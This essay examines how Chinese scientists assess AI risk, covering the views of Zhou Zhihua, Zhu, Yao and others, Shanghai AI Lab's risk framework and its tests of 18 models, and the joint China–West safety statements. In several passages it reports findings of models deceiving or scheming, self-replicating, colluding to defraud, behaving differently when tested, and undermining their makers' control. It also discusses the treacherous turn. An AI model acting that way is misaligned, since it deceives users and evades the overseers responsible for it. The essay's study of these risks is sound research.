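In a 2022 discussion of human and artificial intelligence with six other Chinese scientists, Zhou gave a reason for expecting a crisis. Weijie Zhao recorded the conversation for the journal National Science Review in *Inspired, but not mimicking* (2022). Zhou said that computer scientists want to make tools that obey and help people, so they don't need self-conscious organisms, which might disobey people or even replace them on the planet.

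Zhou likes to compare AI with aeroplanes. People got the idea of flight from birds but built machines that work quite differently. In a 2017 profile in the newspaper People's Daily, which Nanjing University reproduced as *Professor Zhi-Hua Zhou, Active Both in Cutting-Edge Research and Science Popularization*, he noted that aeroplanes fly higher and farther than birds but cannot give birth to "little airplanes". Nobody regards this as a defect, and by the same reasoning, a tool that diagnoses faults in a power plant is no worse for lacking a mind of its own.

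Zhou probably did not get the argument from Western AI safety researchers in person. He took all three of his degrees at Nanjing and discovered machine learning there in 1995 through a twelve-year-old book in the library. The university had no internet connection at the time. When he wrote the 2018 article, few people at Chinese institutions had any contact with Western AI safety work. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published by the Future of Humanity Institute that March, reported that only one of the more than 150 people at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, worked at a Chinese institution. None of the 37 researchers whom the Future of Life Institute had funded to study AI safety worked at one.

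But Zhou could have learned from others that a conscious machine might turn on people. By 2017 he was a fellow of five international scientific associations, and anyone in his position would have known about Hawking's and Musk's warnings. He also told People's Daily that strong AI often appears in science fiction films. His conclusion is more distinctive. Bostrom looked for ways to make superintelligence safe, whereas Zhou advised his colleagues not to try to build strong AI at all, which is closer to the ban Zhao Tingyang proposed the same year. Zhou gave up little by taking this position, since he had no interest in building strong AI himself.

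Zhou assumes that strong AI will appear only if someone sets out to build it, and that it will be conscious. Large language models cast doubt on both assumptions. Companies trained them to predict text and then made them more useful, and they became able to do a very wide range of tasks without anyone trying to make them conscious. If tools can become strong AI one improvement at a time, a researcher who follows Zhou's advice will not know when to stop.

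### Song-Chun Zhu's other road to AGI

Song-Chun Zhu spent most of his career in the United States. According to lecture slides on his career, he studied in China until 1991 and then at Harvard, where the mathematician David Mumford supervised his work on statistical models of intelligence. He became a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and led two large Pentagon-funded research programmes on how machines can understand scenes and events, the second jointly with British universities. He moved back to Beijing in 2020 and is now dean of Peking University's AI institute.

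In January 2025 Zhu told Economic View, an online outlet of a state news agency, that the race to AGI is partly a struggle over who controls the narrative. According to *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), he thinks the United States has convinced the world that AGI requires enormous amounts of data, computing power and advanced chips, and that other countries then lose confidence and their investors send money to American technology companies. He was just as impatient with Chinese companies that rushed out imitations of ChatGPT in 2023. He wanted China to follow Mao Zedong's phrase 你打你的、我打我的 ("you fight your way, I fight mine"), which the English translation of the interview renders as "you do you, and I'll do me".

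Eight days after the interview appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The release supported Zhu's complaint that American companies had exaggerated the barriers to entry, but it gave less support to his alternative, because R1 is a large language model.

Zhu thinks general AI must be able to handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions according to values, none of which a program driven passively by data can do. The interview's translators avoided translating 通用人工智能 as "AGI" because Chinese writers usually use the term for broadly capable AI, without implying that it thinks like a person. But Zhu does imply this, because he wants machines to be able to represent everything that people can, including the intentions behind what they see.

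Zhu calls his method "small data, big tasks", and often illustrates it with a crow that drops nuts on a road for cars to crack. Because it wants to eat, the crow works this out from a few observations of nuts, cars and traffic rather than from millions of examples. Zhu regards language models as parrots, which can repeat a lot of speech but cannot solve a problem in this way. To measure progress, he proposes the Tong Test, which borrows from tests of infant development and assesses a machine's values as well as its abilities.

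Zhu describes this programme in Confucian terms. He speaks of establishing a heart for machines (为机器立心), adapting a famous line by the eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai about establishing a heart for heaven and earth. In the interview he said he wanted agents that balance "heart" and "logic". These are probably *xin* (心), the heart or mind, and *li* (理), the principle or order in things, which Confucian philosophers debated for centuries. Roughly, *li* covers how the world works and *xin* covers what an agent values. He also said that the mechanism of intelligence lies in "subjective idealism", the label Chinese Marxist textbooks give to Wang Yangming, a Confucian who held that principle is found in the mind.

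The Confucian terms do not seem to be the source of Zhu's programme. According to the same slides, he turned to cognitive science, common sense and small data in 2010, when he was in Los Angeles. Without the terms, he would still be proposing agents with world models and explicit values, and tests based on child development. The terms may help him present the programme as Chinese thought, which he says China needs to stop imitating the West. Zhu is therefore only a partial exception to Labenz's impression that Chinese AI researchers ignore traditional philosophy.

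His argument offers little support for concern about AI risk. If large models are the wrong road to AGI, AGI is further away than the companies building them believe, and action is less urgent. In 2017 he complained, evidently about Hawking, that the physicist people kept bringing out to predict the end of humanity had studied black holes in the 1970s and had never worked on AI.

But if Zhu is right about how to build AGI, the control problem may be harder. He wants a machine that finds its own tasks and acts on its own values, the kind of system that worries Bostrom. Zhu hopes its values will keep it aligned with people. If the values turn out slightly wrong, its initiative will make it harder to correct than a language model that waits for instructions. In the interview he said only that the Tong Test also offers solutions to problems of AI safety and governance. His optimism therefore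 depends heavily on whether a test can reveal what a machine values, and the treacherous turn is a reason to doubt that it can.

### The scientists who disagreed

Zhou's warning reached English-speaking readers as a quotation. The Future of Life Institute quotes it in slides under the heading "Influential thinkers believe there is a potential existential risk", which is accurate but incomplete. In 2022, Zhou used the same argument to reassure people. He said that most AI researchers want only to make tools, and that they should explain this better to a public that feels threatened. He accepts that a conscious machine could be catastrophic, but he does not think his colleagues are building one.

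Others in the same discussion thought strong AI was impossible. Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that a machine with all of human intelligence was "neither possible nor necessary". Four years earlier, he had told the legislature that human-level intelligence was the field's ultimate goal, though still a long way off. Either he had changed his mind or he spoke differently to politicians. He considered deepfakes one of the most urgent problems, and said that whether AI is a devil or an angel depends on who uses it.

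Lin Huimin, a computer scientist who chaired the discussion, went further and argued that computers can do only what people instruct them to do and cannot extend their own abilities. If so, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion can never begin. Lin relied on a proof that no computer can generate a program for every possible requirement. Human programmers cannot do this either, and the proof does not rule out a computer that can write programs for most requirements that people actually have. Language models now write working software from ordinary descriptions.

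Zhou also had technical doubts about one proposed route to superintelligence, machines that imitate the spikes of real neurons, which is the kind Huang Tiejun works on. He told the other participants that half a century of such attempts had produced very limited results. The psychologist Fu Xiaolan disagreed with Zhou, suggesting that machines might need self-consciousness to live alongside people. The neuroscientist Gu Yong, another participant, said that keeping chatbots controllable was a big challenge, but he was talking about the bad language and improper opinions they pick up from their training data. Like Zhang, he described a problem of reliability in terms of control.

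Zeng and Sun found similar dissent in their 2021 survey. People in AI, technology development and the natural sciences were more likely than people in the humanities and other professions to say that strong AI would never arrive. Some of the experts with honours objected that science still knew very little about the basis of human intelligence. Another objection was that computers run on mathematical logic, which cannot capture the role of probability in human society. This is a poor argument, because computers routinely handle probabilities, including in the statistical models that Zhu built at Harvard. The objection about human intelligence was stronger in 2021, but language models have since become very capable without a theory of the brain.

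Anyone who collects only the worried scientists will greatly overestimate the evidence for AI risk. Suppose China has 100 prominent AI researchers, each with a 30% chance of publicly expressing concern if AI is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is not. Someone looking for ten worried researchers is almost certain to find them if AI is dangerous, and has a 99.8% chance of finding them if it is not. By Goldman's condition, the ten quotations are therefore almost no evidence that AI is dangerous.

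If exactly 20 of the 100 were worried, and all 100 had made up their minds independently, a complete count would favour the view that AI is not dangerous by about 13 to 1. The collector could still publish 20 alarming quotations. Correlated errors would make the count weaker evidence, but the collection would still leave out the people who were not worried.

Nobody has made such a count, and it would be difficult. Researchers who consider strong AI impossible have little reason to write about it, so a search of published work will miss many of them. The dissenters also shouldn't all get equal weight, since events have counted against Lin's argument more than Zhang's. Still, the open disagreement makes the warnings somewhat better evidence. Tan and Lin held senior posts and dismissed strong AI in print, in the same conversation as Zhou, so a prominent Chinese scientist was evidently free to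 take either side.

Chinese dissent may also have common sources. In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a long popular essay on superintelligence, and by February a Chinese translation was spreading on WeChat. William Wang replied that June in a column for the China Computer Federation's magazine, where he asked whether singularity theory was science or junk science. He pointed out that Urban was a politics graduate and that his hand-drawn charts were not based on real data. Wang wrote as an AI researcher working at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

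## Safety research at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, also worked in the United States, spending more than a decade at IBM before leading AI work at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. The Chinese government backs his laboratory. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes the laboratory's main aims as supporting the Chinese AI industry and making technical breakthroughs. The laboratory has one of the largest clusters of safety research in China, although safety is not its stated focus.

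### The 45-degree law

On 4 July 2024, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zhou showed a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. According to that day's *Xinmin Evening News* (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, he said that capability was growing exponentially while safety work was fragmented and usually came after the fact. Safety also had far fewer skilled people, less computing power and weaker commercial backing. He proposed that capability and safety should rise together over the long run, along a line at roughly 45 degrees. Safety could briefly fall below or rise above the line, but it should not stay below for long. It should not stay above for long either, because that would hold back development and industry.

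Zhou called this the AI-45° balance law. In practice it recommends only that safety keep up with capability, because the angle has no fixed meaning. A 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability means that safety gains one unit whenever capability does, but neither has a natural unit. Scoring capability out of 200 instead of 100 would turn the same progress into a slope of 1/2, which is about 27 degrees.

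The short-term dips are a bigger problem. A factory that neglects safety for a few months can catch up after its first accidents, but people may be unable to reverse a loss of control. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the laboratory's paper on the idea, added red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines for early warning. These lines matter more than the angle for preventing a catastrophe.

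Zhou said little about loss of control in his speech. He listed public worries about privacy, fake content, prejudice and jobs, then mentioned machines escaping control as something from science fiction films. He said most of these risks were still only potential. He also cited the 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI scientists and public figures compared AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war, so he knew the Western argument when he proposed the law. He dates his thinking about AGI to 2015 or 2016, but according to Zheng (2024), in *WAIC 2024| 专家:通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径*, those early ideas were about which kind of AI would lead to AGI. His public statements on safety are more recent.

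Chinese state media have given the law a more traditional origin. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes it as a Chinese solution that embodies the "Oriental philosophy" of dynamic balance. The article does not connect Zhou with any philosopher or text. The thinker Zhou honoured in the speech was Judea Pearl, an American computer scientist.

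### A similar graph from METR

In a footnote, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that Zhou may have got his graph from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR had published a graph with dangerous capabilities on the horizontal axis and protective measures on the vertical. This was very likely the graph in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, about nine months before Zhou's speech. METR used it to illustrate a policy under which AI companies decide in advance which capabilities their current protections can handle, and stop scaling up if a model exceeds those capabilities.

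The footnote relies only on the likeness and the timing. If anyone copying METR would have drawn such a graph, and one in three people who independently wanted to show safety lagging behind capability would have drawn it too, then the likeness multiplies the odds of borrowing by three. That is weak evidence, and one in three may be too low, because a diagonal line is an almost inevitable way to show two quantities that ought to grow together.

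METR and Zhou also use their graphs to give different advice. METR wants protections to stay ahead of dangerous capabilities, whereas Zhou thinks safety should not stay ahead for long. METR's horizontal axis covers only dangerous capabilities, while Zhou's covers capability in general. Yang and colleagues do not cite METR, but they do cite the responsible scaling policy that Anthropic published in the same month as METR's post, so the laboratory could have got the idea without seeing METR's graph. The laboratory was citing METR's 2023 work by July 2025, but that does not show whether Zhou had read it a year earlier.

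Borrowing is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if it were proven, it would matter little, because the graph is not evidence that AI is dangerous. It rests on the factual claim that safety gets far less investment than capability, which Zhou could see for himself as the head of a laboratory.

### The ladder

Zhou's route to the 45-degree line is a "causal ladder" of techniques, named after Pearl's ladder of causation. Pearl's has three rungs. On the lowest, people notice that things go together, as a falling barometer goes with rain. On the middle rung they ask what would happen if they intervened, for example by pushing the needle down. On the highest they ask what would have happened if things had been different. Zhou's version sorts safety techniques in a similar way:

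- Approximate alignment makes a model roughly follow human preferences, for example by training it on good answers.
- Intervention lets people examine how a model works inside and change it.
- Reflection has the model examine the effects of its own actions and improve its understanding of human values.

In July 2024 Zhou said that the field was mostly on the first rung and had begun to try the second. By December, Yang and colleagues thought OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached part of the third.

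Zhou's ladder lacks the mathematical basis of Pearl's, in which no amount of information from a lower rung can, in general, answer a question on a higher one. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Zhou's ladder puts machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose unwanted knowledge or behaviour, on the first rung and training from human feedback on the second, although the two are fundamentally similar. Some entries, such as interpreting a large model's inner workings, are goals researchers have not yet reached. The ladder is a reasonable list of research topics for a safety laboratory, but it contains no new argument that AI is hard to control.

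Zhou has since called for developers to move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", which means building safety in from the start. The laboratory's main example is the model SafeWork-R1. Its makers first trained it on written-out reasoning and then rewarded it for answers that a program could check. Other developers train their reasoning models in much the same way.

### Tests of 18 models

The laboratory's tests give much better evidence than its diagrams. They follow the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote in 2025 with Concordia AI, the Beijing group with ties to Oxford. The framework breaks each danger down into where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which ability would make the harm possible. For instance, an amateur might use a downloaded, unmonitored model to correct mistakes in a recipe for a pathogen.

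In the framework, red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines mark scenarios that could lead to them. A model in the green zone is fit for routine use. In the yellow zone it needs stronger safeguards, and in the red zone its developers should suspend its development or use.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this scheme to 18 language models. Nine were American, eight came from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, and one was French. None were the laboratory's own. The table gives the results, with the nearest category in Western work on dangerous capabilities.

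| Risk area | Result, July 2025 | Nearest Western category |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | Advanced cyberoffence |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Automated AI research |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most models possibly yellow | Help with bioweapons |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Autonomous replication |
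| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Scheming |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Persuasion |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned | No close match |

No model crossed a red line. But newer models had lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

Most of the risk categories are Western. METR's 2023 post used bioweapons and autonomous replication as its two examples, and METR's sample policy for AI companies lists cyberoffence and automated AI research. OpenAI committed in 2023 to tracking four risks, including persuasion, but dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025. The Shanghai researchers kept it, and most of the models they tested reached the yellow zone for it. They also tested whether groups of AI agents would collude to defraud people, but they gave collusion no zone because it depends on more than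 a single model's abilities.

METR and the Shanghai researchers both use the category of automated research, but their concerns differ. METR worries that AI that improves AI could outpace the people working on safety. The Shanghai researchers say their test in this category looks for models that appear to pursue the goal their developers set while secretly pursuing another. They call the secret goal a "mesa-objective", a term Western AI safety researchers coined in 2019. Their result is reassuring about hidden goals but shows little about how much AI could speed up research.

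The thresholds are also only partly alike. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, none of them Chinese. Most of the 12 name capabilities that would require new safeguards, as the yellow lines do, and METR advises companies to pause if they cannot improve protections quickly, which resembles the red zone. But Shanghai's red lines are unacceptable outcomes, while Western thresholds are usually model capabilities. METR's sample policy suggests counting a risk as catastrophic if it could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. The Shanghai researchers chose risks that could threaten public health, national security or "societal stability", a long-standing concern of the Chinese state that may help explain why they kept persuasion on their list.

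A company's policy also commits the company itself. Zhou's laboratory can put an Alibaba model in the red zone but cannot make Alibaba stop. Zhou does have some influence on official standards as chair of a national working group, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Labenz's best guess is that Chinese developers had not published such policies because people there see setting standards as the government's job. In November 2026, staff from Concordia and the Chinese developer Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a policy of this kind for models that anyone can download.

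The laboratory's February 2026 update, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. It adds tests of "mis-evolution", in which an AI agent gets worse as it adds to its own memory and tools. None of METR's examples covers this, so the researchers may have come up with the question themselves.

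### A field modelled on the West

Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI has grown quickly. Concordia AI counted a couple of papers a month in 2023. In May 2024 it reported an average of nearly 15 a month over the previous six months. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia's count as about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Labenz guesses that the English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month.

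These counts are a better measure of research activity than of what researchers believe. Concordia decides which papers qualify, AI research of every kind has expanded, and a student may choose the subject because it is growing. Labenz asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about their estimates of the chance of doom. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that. The professor's circle did not read "AI 2027" because it was "too political".

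Chinese safety researchers often openly model their organisations and topics on Western ones. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University's College of AI. Speakers repeatedly said they hoped to become like Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, where safety researchers share offices. They had counted about 16 such hubs worldwide, and planned to send students abroad and bring in foreign researchers. Their slides showed the logos of METR, Apollo Research, Palisade Research, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute as earlier work and inspiration.

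The papers also cite or resemble Western safety work. *R²AI* (2025), whose last author is Zhou Bowen, cites Guaranteed Safe AI in its opening paragraph, a mainly Western programme that aims to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits. Another Chinese paper introduces a test for deception much like Apollo Research's. According to The Cognitive Revolution, one large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads the American safety debate every day and writes a report on it.

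One possible exception is a proposal Labenz heard in a talk at an event near the 2026 World AI Conference. The talk was about models built from many "experts", smaller networks that each handle some of the input. The speaker proposed confining dangerous knowledge to particular experts and switching them off. The American company AE Studio and Anthropic had published a very similar method that same month, and the show notes describe the Chinese work as independent. But independence is hard to establish here, because the American method builds on a paper public since October 2024, and both teams may have started from it.

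Chinese AI safety researchers have different funding from Western ones. Western AI safety developed largely in nonprofits funded by a few wealthy donors, while most of the Chinese groups are in universities. Western donors who want to hear that AI is dangerous therefore have less influence over Chinese researchers. Chinese researchers face other pressures, including from a government that wants its AI industry to be both strong and controllable.

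### Borrowed questions, new measurements

All this borrowing would make Chinese opinions about AI risk weak evidence, but it matters less for measurements. A Chinese team that tests a Chinese model for deception may have borrowed the question, but its result is still new evidence as long as the team would have been less likely to report deception if the model had been honest.

The Shanghai researchers found that persuasion was a problem in most models and that several reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception, but they cleared every model on cyber offence. If they had merely been repeating Western fears, they would probably have found more danger. They were not simply promoting Chinese industry either, since they reported that safety scores were falling. Other Chinese teams have reported models that can copy themselves and models that behave differently when they detect that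 they are being tested.

A second measurement adds more evidence when it uses different models and methods from the first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a Western team finds that reasoning models deceive people, and there is a 50% chance that this is a general feature of such models and a 50% chance that it comes from that team's models or methods. If the effect is general, a second team would find it 90% of the time. If it isn't, a second team using different models and methods might still find it 20% of the time, so its agreement would raise the 50% to about 82%. A team that repeated a flawed test on the same models might find it 80% of the time, so its agreement would raise the 50% only to about 53%.

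The Shanghai tests are partly independent of Western work. A new team ran them and included eight Chinese models, though half of all the models tested were American ones that others could test too. The team ran some of its tests of general ability with Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and others with OpenCompass, a Chinese platform. It also adopted Western ideas of what counts as scheming. If those ideas are wrong, for example because role-play is counted as a real intention, careful researchers in China and the West will make the same mistake, as Lahno's doctors do when they all rely on the PSA test.

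Concordia runs a public monitor that scores 47 models on capability and safety. FAR.AI, an American research group, measures how hard it is to trick models into ignoring their safeguards. Both found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the safest and that Chinese models were less safe. Their agreement is more convincing because they used different methods. Concordia published its ranking in China, in Chinese, even though it was unfavorable to Chinese models.

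Later measurements are also less reassuring than the Shanghai results of July 2025. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Outside tests like these matter more because Chinese developers publish few of their own. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. The firm found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch.

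These measurements are mainly evidence about whether AI is hard to control. The Shanghai researchers still rely on the same arguments as everyone else for the claim that losing control would be catastrophic.

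## Statements signed by Chinese and Western scientists together

Since 2023, scientists in China and the West have signed joint statements on the dangers of AI. These are probably the best-known evidence that concern about AI risk is international, because the signatories are famous and several of the statements mention extinction or loss of control.

| Date | Text | Organisers | Main claim or demand |
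|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Center for AI Safety | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
| October 2023 | First dialogue, near Oxford | Four scientists, two of them Chinese | Uncontrolled development could pose unacceptable risks to humanity |
| March 2024 | Second dialogue, Beijing | Safe AI Forum, BAAI | AI must not cross certain red lines |
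| May 2024 | Article in *Science* | Yoshua Bengio and co-authors | People could lose control of AI irreversibly |
| September 2024 | Third dialogue, Venice | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety is a global public good |
| July 2025 | Fourth dialogue, Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, two Shanghai institutes | Some systems already undermine their makers' control |
| October 2025 | Call to prohibit superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support |
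| April 2026 | Fifth dialogue, London | Safe AI Forum, Oxford's AIGI | States should prevent AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus | Government of Singapore | Priorities for safety research |

Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, signed the one-sentence extinction statement. Five months later Zhang, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao started the International Dialogues on AI Safety. More than 20 scientists and policy experts met for three days at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, announced the result in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), and Tsinghua AIR, which Zhang founded, announced it in Chinese.

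The statements from the later dialogues differ a good deal. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the participants in Beijing wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Those in Shanghai concentrated on deception. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that earlier statements placed the risks mostly in the future, while the Shanghai signers wrote that some current systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine control. The London signers wrote almost entirely about criminals and terrorists using AI, and mentioned loss of control only in a warning at the end.

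Yao, Zhang and the policy scholar Xue Lan also co-wrote the *Science* article. In its first version, from October 2023, they warned of the "marginalization or extinction of humanity" and asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*). Yao and Zhang also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Zhou Zhihua and Zhao Tingyang had each proposed something similar in Chinese seven years earlier, so the idea was present in China before the statement.

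Supporters of the Singapore Consensus commit to less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes itself as an agreement about what to research, not a policy document. Its 14-member steering committee included Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The paper treats models that undermine control as an early warning of worse to come, but people can agree on a list of research topics without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

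### Who paid for the texts and who wrote them

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the first dialogue and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an American research group that tests models' safeguards, and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It takes no money from corporate AI labs. Good Ventures, which funds much of Open Philanthropy's grant-making, lists two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513. The Packard Foundation, another American donor, gave $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026, according to its page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

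Open Philanthropy also supported the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* lists one grant of about $1.9 million and mentions another from April 2023, a month before the statement. Open Philanthropy therefore helped fund the organisations behind five of the nine texts in the table: the extinction statement and the four dialogues after the first.

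This money is unlikely to have changed Yao's mind about AI and is more likely to have affected who attended the meetings. On the day the Ditchley statement came out, Heide and two colleagues published a guide to running such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). Their stated goal is to make these events as effective as possible at reducing large-scale risks from advanced AI. An organiser with that goal has little reason to invite Lin Huimin, who thought computers could never extend their own abilities.

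The Chinese participants had a chance to influence the wording. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) says that the scientists and governance experts drafted the London text together over three days. But they seem to have settled it in English. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints both versions and labels the English as the original and the Chinese as the official translation. Near the end, the English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference is probably a translator's mistake, but it suggests that the signers agreed to a general message without checking every figure in both languages.

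Some people worked on several of these texts. Sören Mindermann, a British-based researcher, was an author of the *Science* article, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus and an author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which lists Yao, Zhang and Zeng among its contributors. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was also a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng helped coordinate the writing. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, therefore had a real part in the drafting, although it is the one with the closest ties to Oxford.

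### Forty-four signatures from 25 people

A signature shows that someone accepted a text, but not where they got the idea. If Bengio and Yao had written separate essays that both warned about machines that copy themselves, their agreement would be informative. But they signed the same statement, so their words match whether or not AI is dangerous. By Goldman's condition, the match adds no evidence beyond Yao's willingness to sign.

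Willingness to sign is some evidence of agreement, because people could refuse. Only some of the Ditchley participants signed. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai dialogue, which his laboratory co-hosted, but he isn't among the 32 signers listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. He may have had an institutional reason for not signing, or no particular reason, and nobody publishes a list of people who read a statement and declined to sign it.

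Counting signatures also overstates the number of independent opinions. People working in China signed 44 times across the four dialogues (4, 13, 12 and 15 times, in order), but those signatures came from only 25 people. Yao and Zhang signed all four times. Seven of the 25 work at Tsinghua, and two of those seven also work at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. If the errors in the 25 people's judgments had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their opinions would carry about as much information as those of two independent people.

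Signers can also disagree about important matters that a statement leaves out. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed statements with Bengio in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In February 2025 she argued in a Hong Kong newspaper that open-source models have safety advantages because outsiders can find their faults, which contradicted Bengio's warnings about releasing powerful models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes her article as a direct challenge to him.

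### Andrew Yao's reasons

Yao is probably the most respected computer scientist in China. He was born there but earned doctorates from Harvard and the University of Illinois, taught at leading American universities for about thirty years, and won the Turing Award. He moved to Tsinghua in 2004. Sheehan reports that Yao began mentioning AI safety in public talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently from 2023.

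He made his strongest statement at the opening of the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said people had suddenly discovered how to make "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves. He asked whether humans could be sure of living with it, and answered that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction could come either from the nature of the computer or from malicious people.

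This claim is more alarming than anything in the joint texts, so Yao was not just repeating the agreed wording. But he gave little argument for it. More powerful species do not always eliminate weaker ones, and he did not explain why this one would. Russell makes a similar comparison in *Human Compatible*, which he calls the gorilla problem because gorillas now depend on a more intelligent species for their survival. The Chinese edition came out in 2020, at about the time Yao started to talk about safety, so he may have got the idea from Russell. But the comparison is obvious enough that he could also have thought of it himself.

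A year later Yao gave a reason that sounds much more like his own. According to Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he said that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. Much of Yao's research is about what an algorithm can guarantee in the worst case. A mathematician can prove, for example, that a standard sorting method puts every possible list in the right order. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model will behave well on every input, so engineers have to rely on tests.

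Tests give much weaker assurance. A system that fails with probability p on each random input will pass n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a model passes 10,000 random tests, its makers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. A service with a billion requests a day could still fail about 300,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that users' requests resemble the tests, which isn't true if an attacker chooses the requests or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

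This argument does not depend on Bostrom, and it makes Yao's concern better evidence that AI may be hard to control. Like Zhang Bo's argument about unreliable networks, however, it does not show that AI threatens humanity, since a system without guarantees may fail often without posing such a threat. Yao attributed the larger concern to other people, saying that several experts had argued that AI might become smarter than humans and then be difficult to control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, published by MIRI, the Berkeley institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes another of Yao's 2025 warnings: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Researchers had already published examples of models deceiving people, so he could have based this warning on their evidence.

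### Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan

Zhang took his doctorate at George Washington University and worked for Microsoft for many years before he joined Baidu. He helped convene the dialogues and signed the Beijing red lines, a list of things AI must never do. About two dozen people signed it with him, so it is hard to tell whether any item was his idea.

In a Chinese talk on the website of Tsinghua AIR, his institute, the speaker says that true AGI may be ten or even twenty years away and that ChatGPT has shown the way to it. The talk's six trends in large models include autonomous agents that plan tasks, write code and work on their own next version. The Beijing signers wanted to stop AI from improving itself without human approval, but the talk presents self-improvement simply as where the field is heading. Someone can hold both views, as many respondents did in Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, but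 the talk gives no reason to expect a catastrophe.

Xue is a public policy scholar, not a computer scientist. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and taught in the United States before returning to Tsinghua in 1996. In 2021, two years before the first joint statement, he chaired the expert committee whose ethical norms called for AI to remain under human control. The later texts he signed are therefore consistent with a position he had already taken in China.

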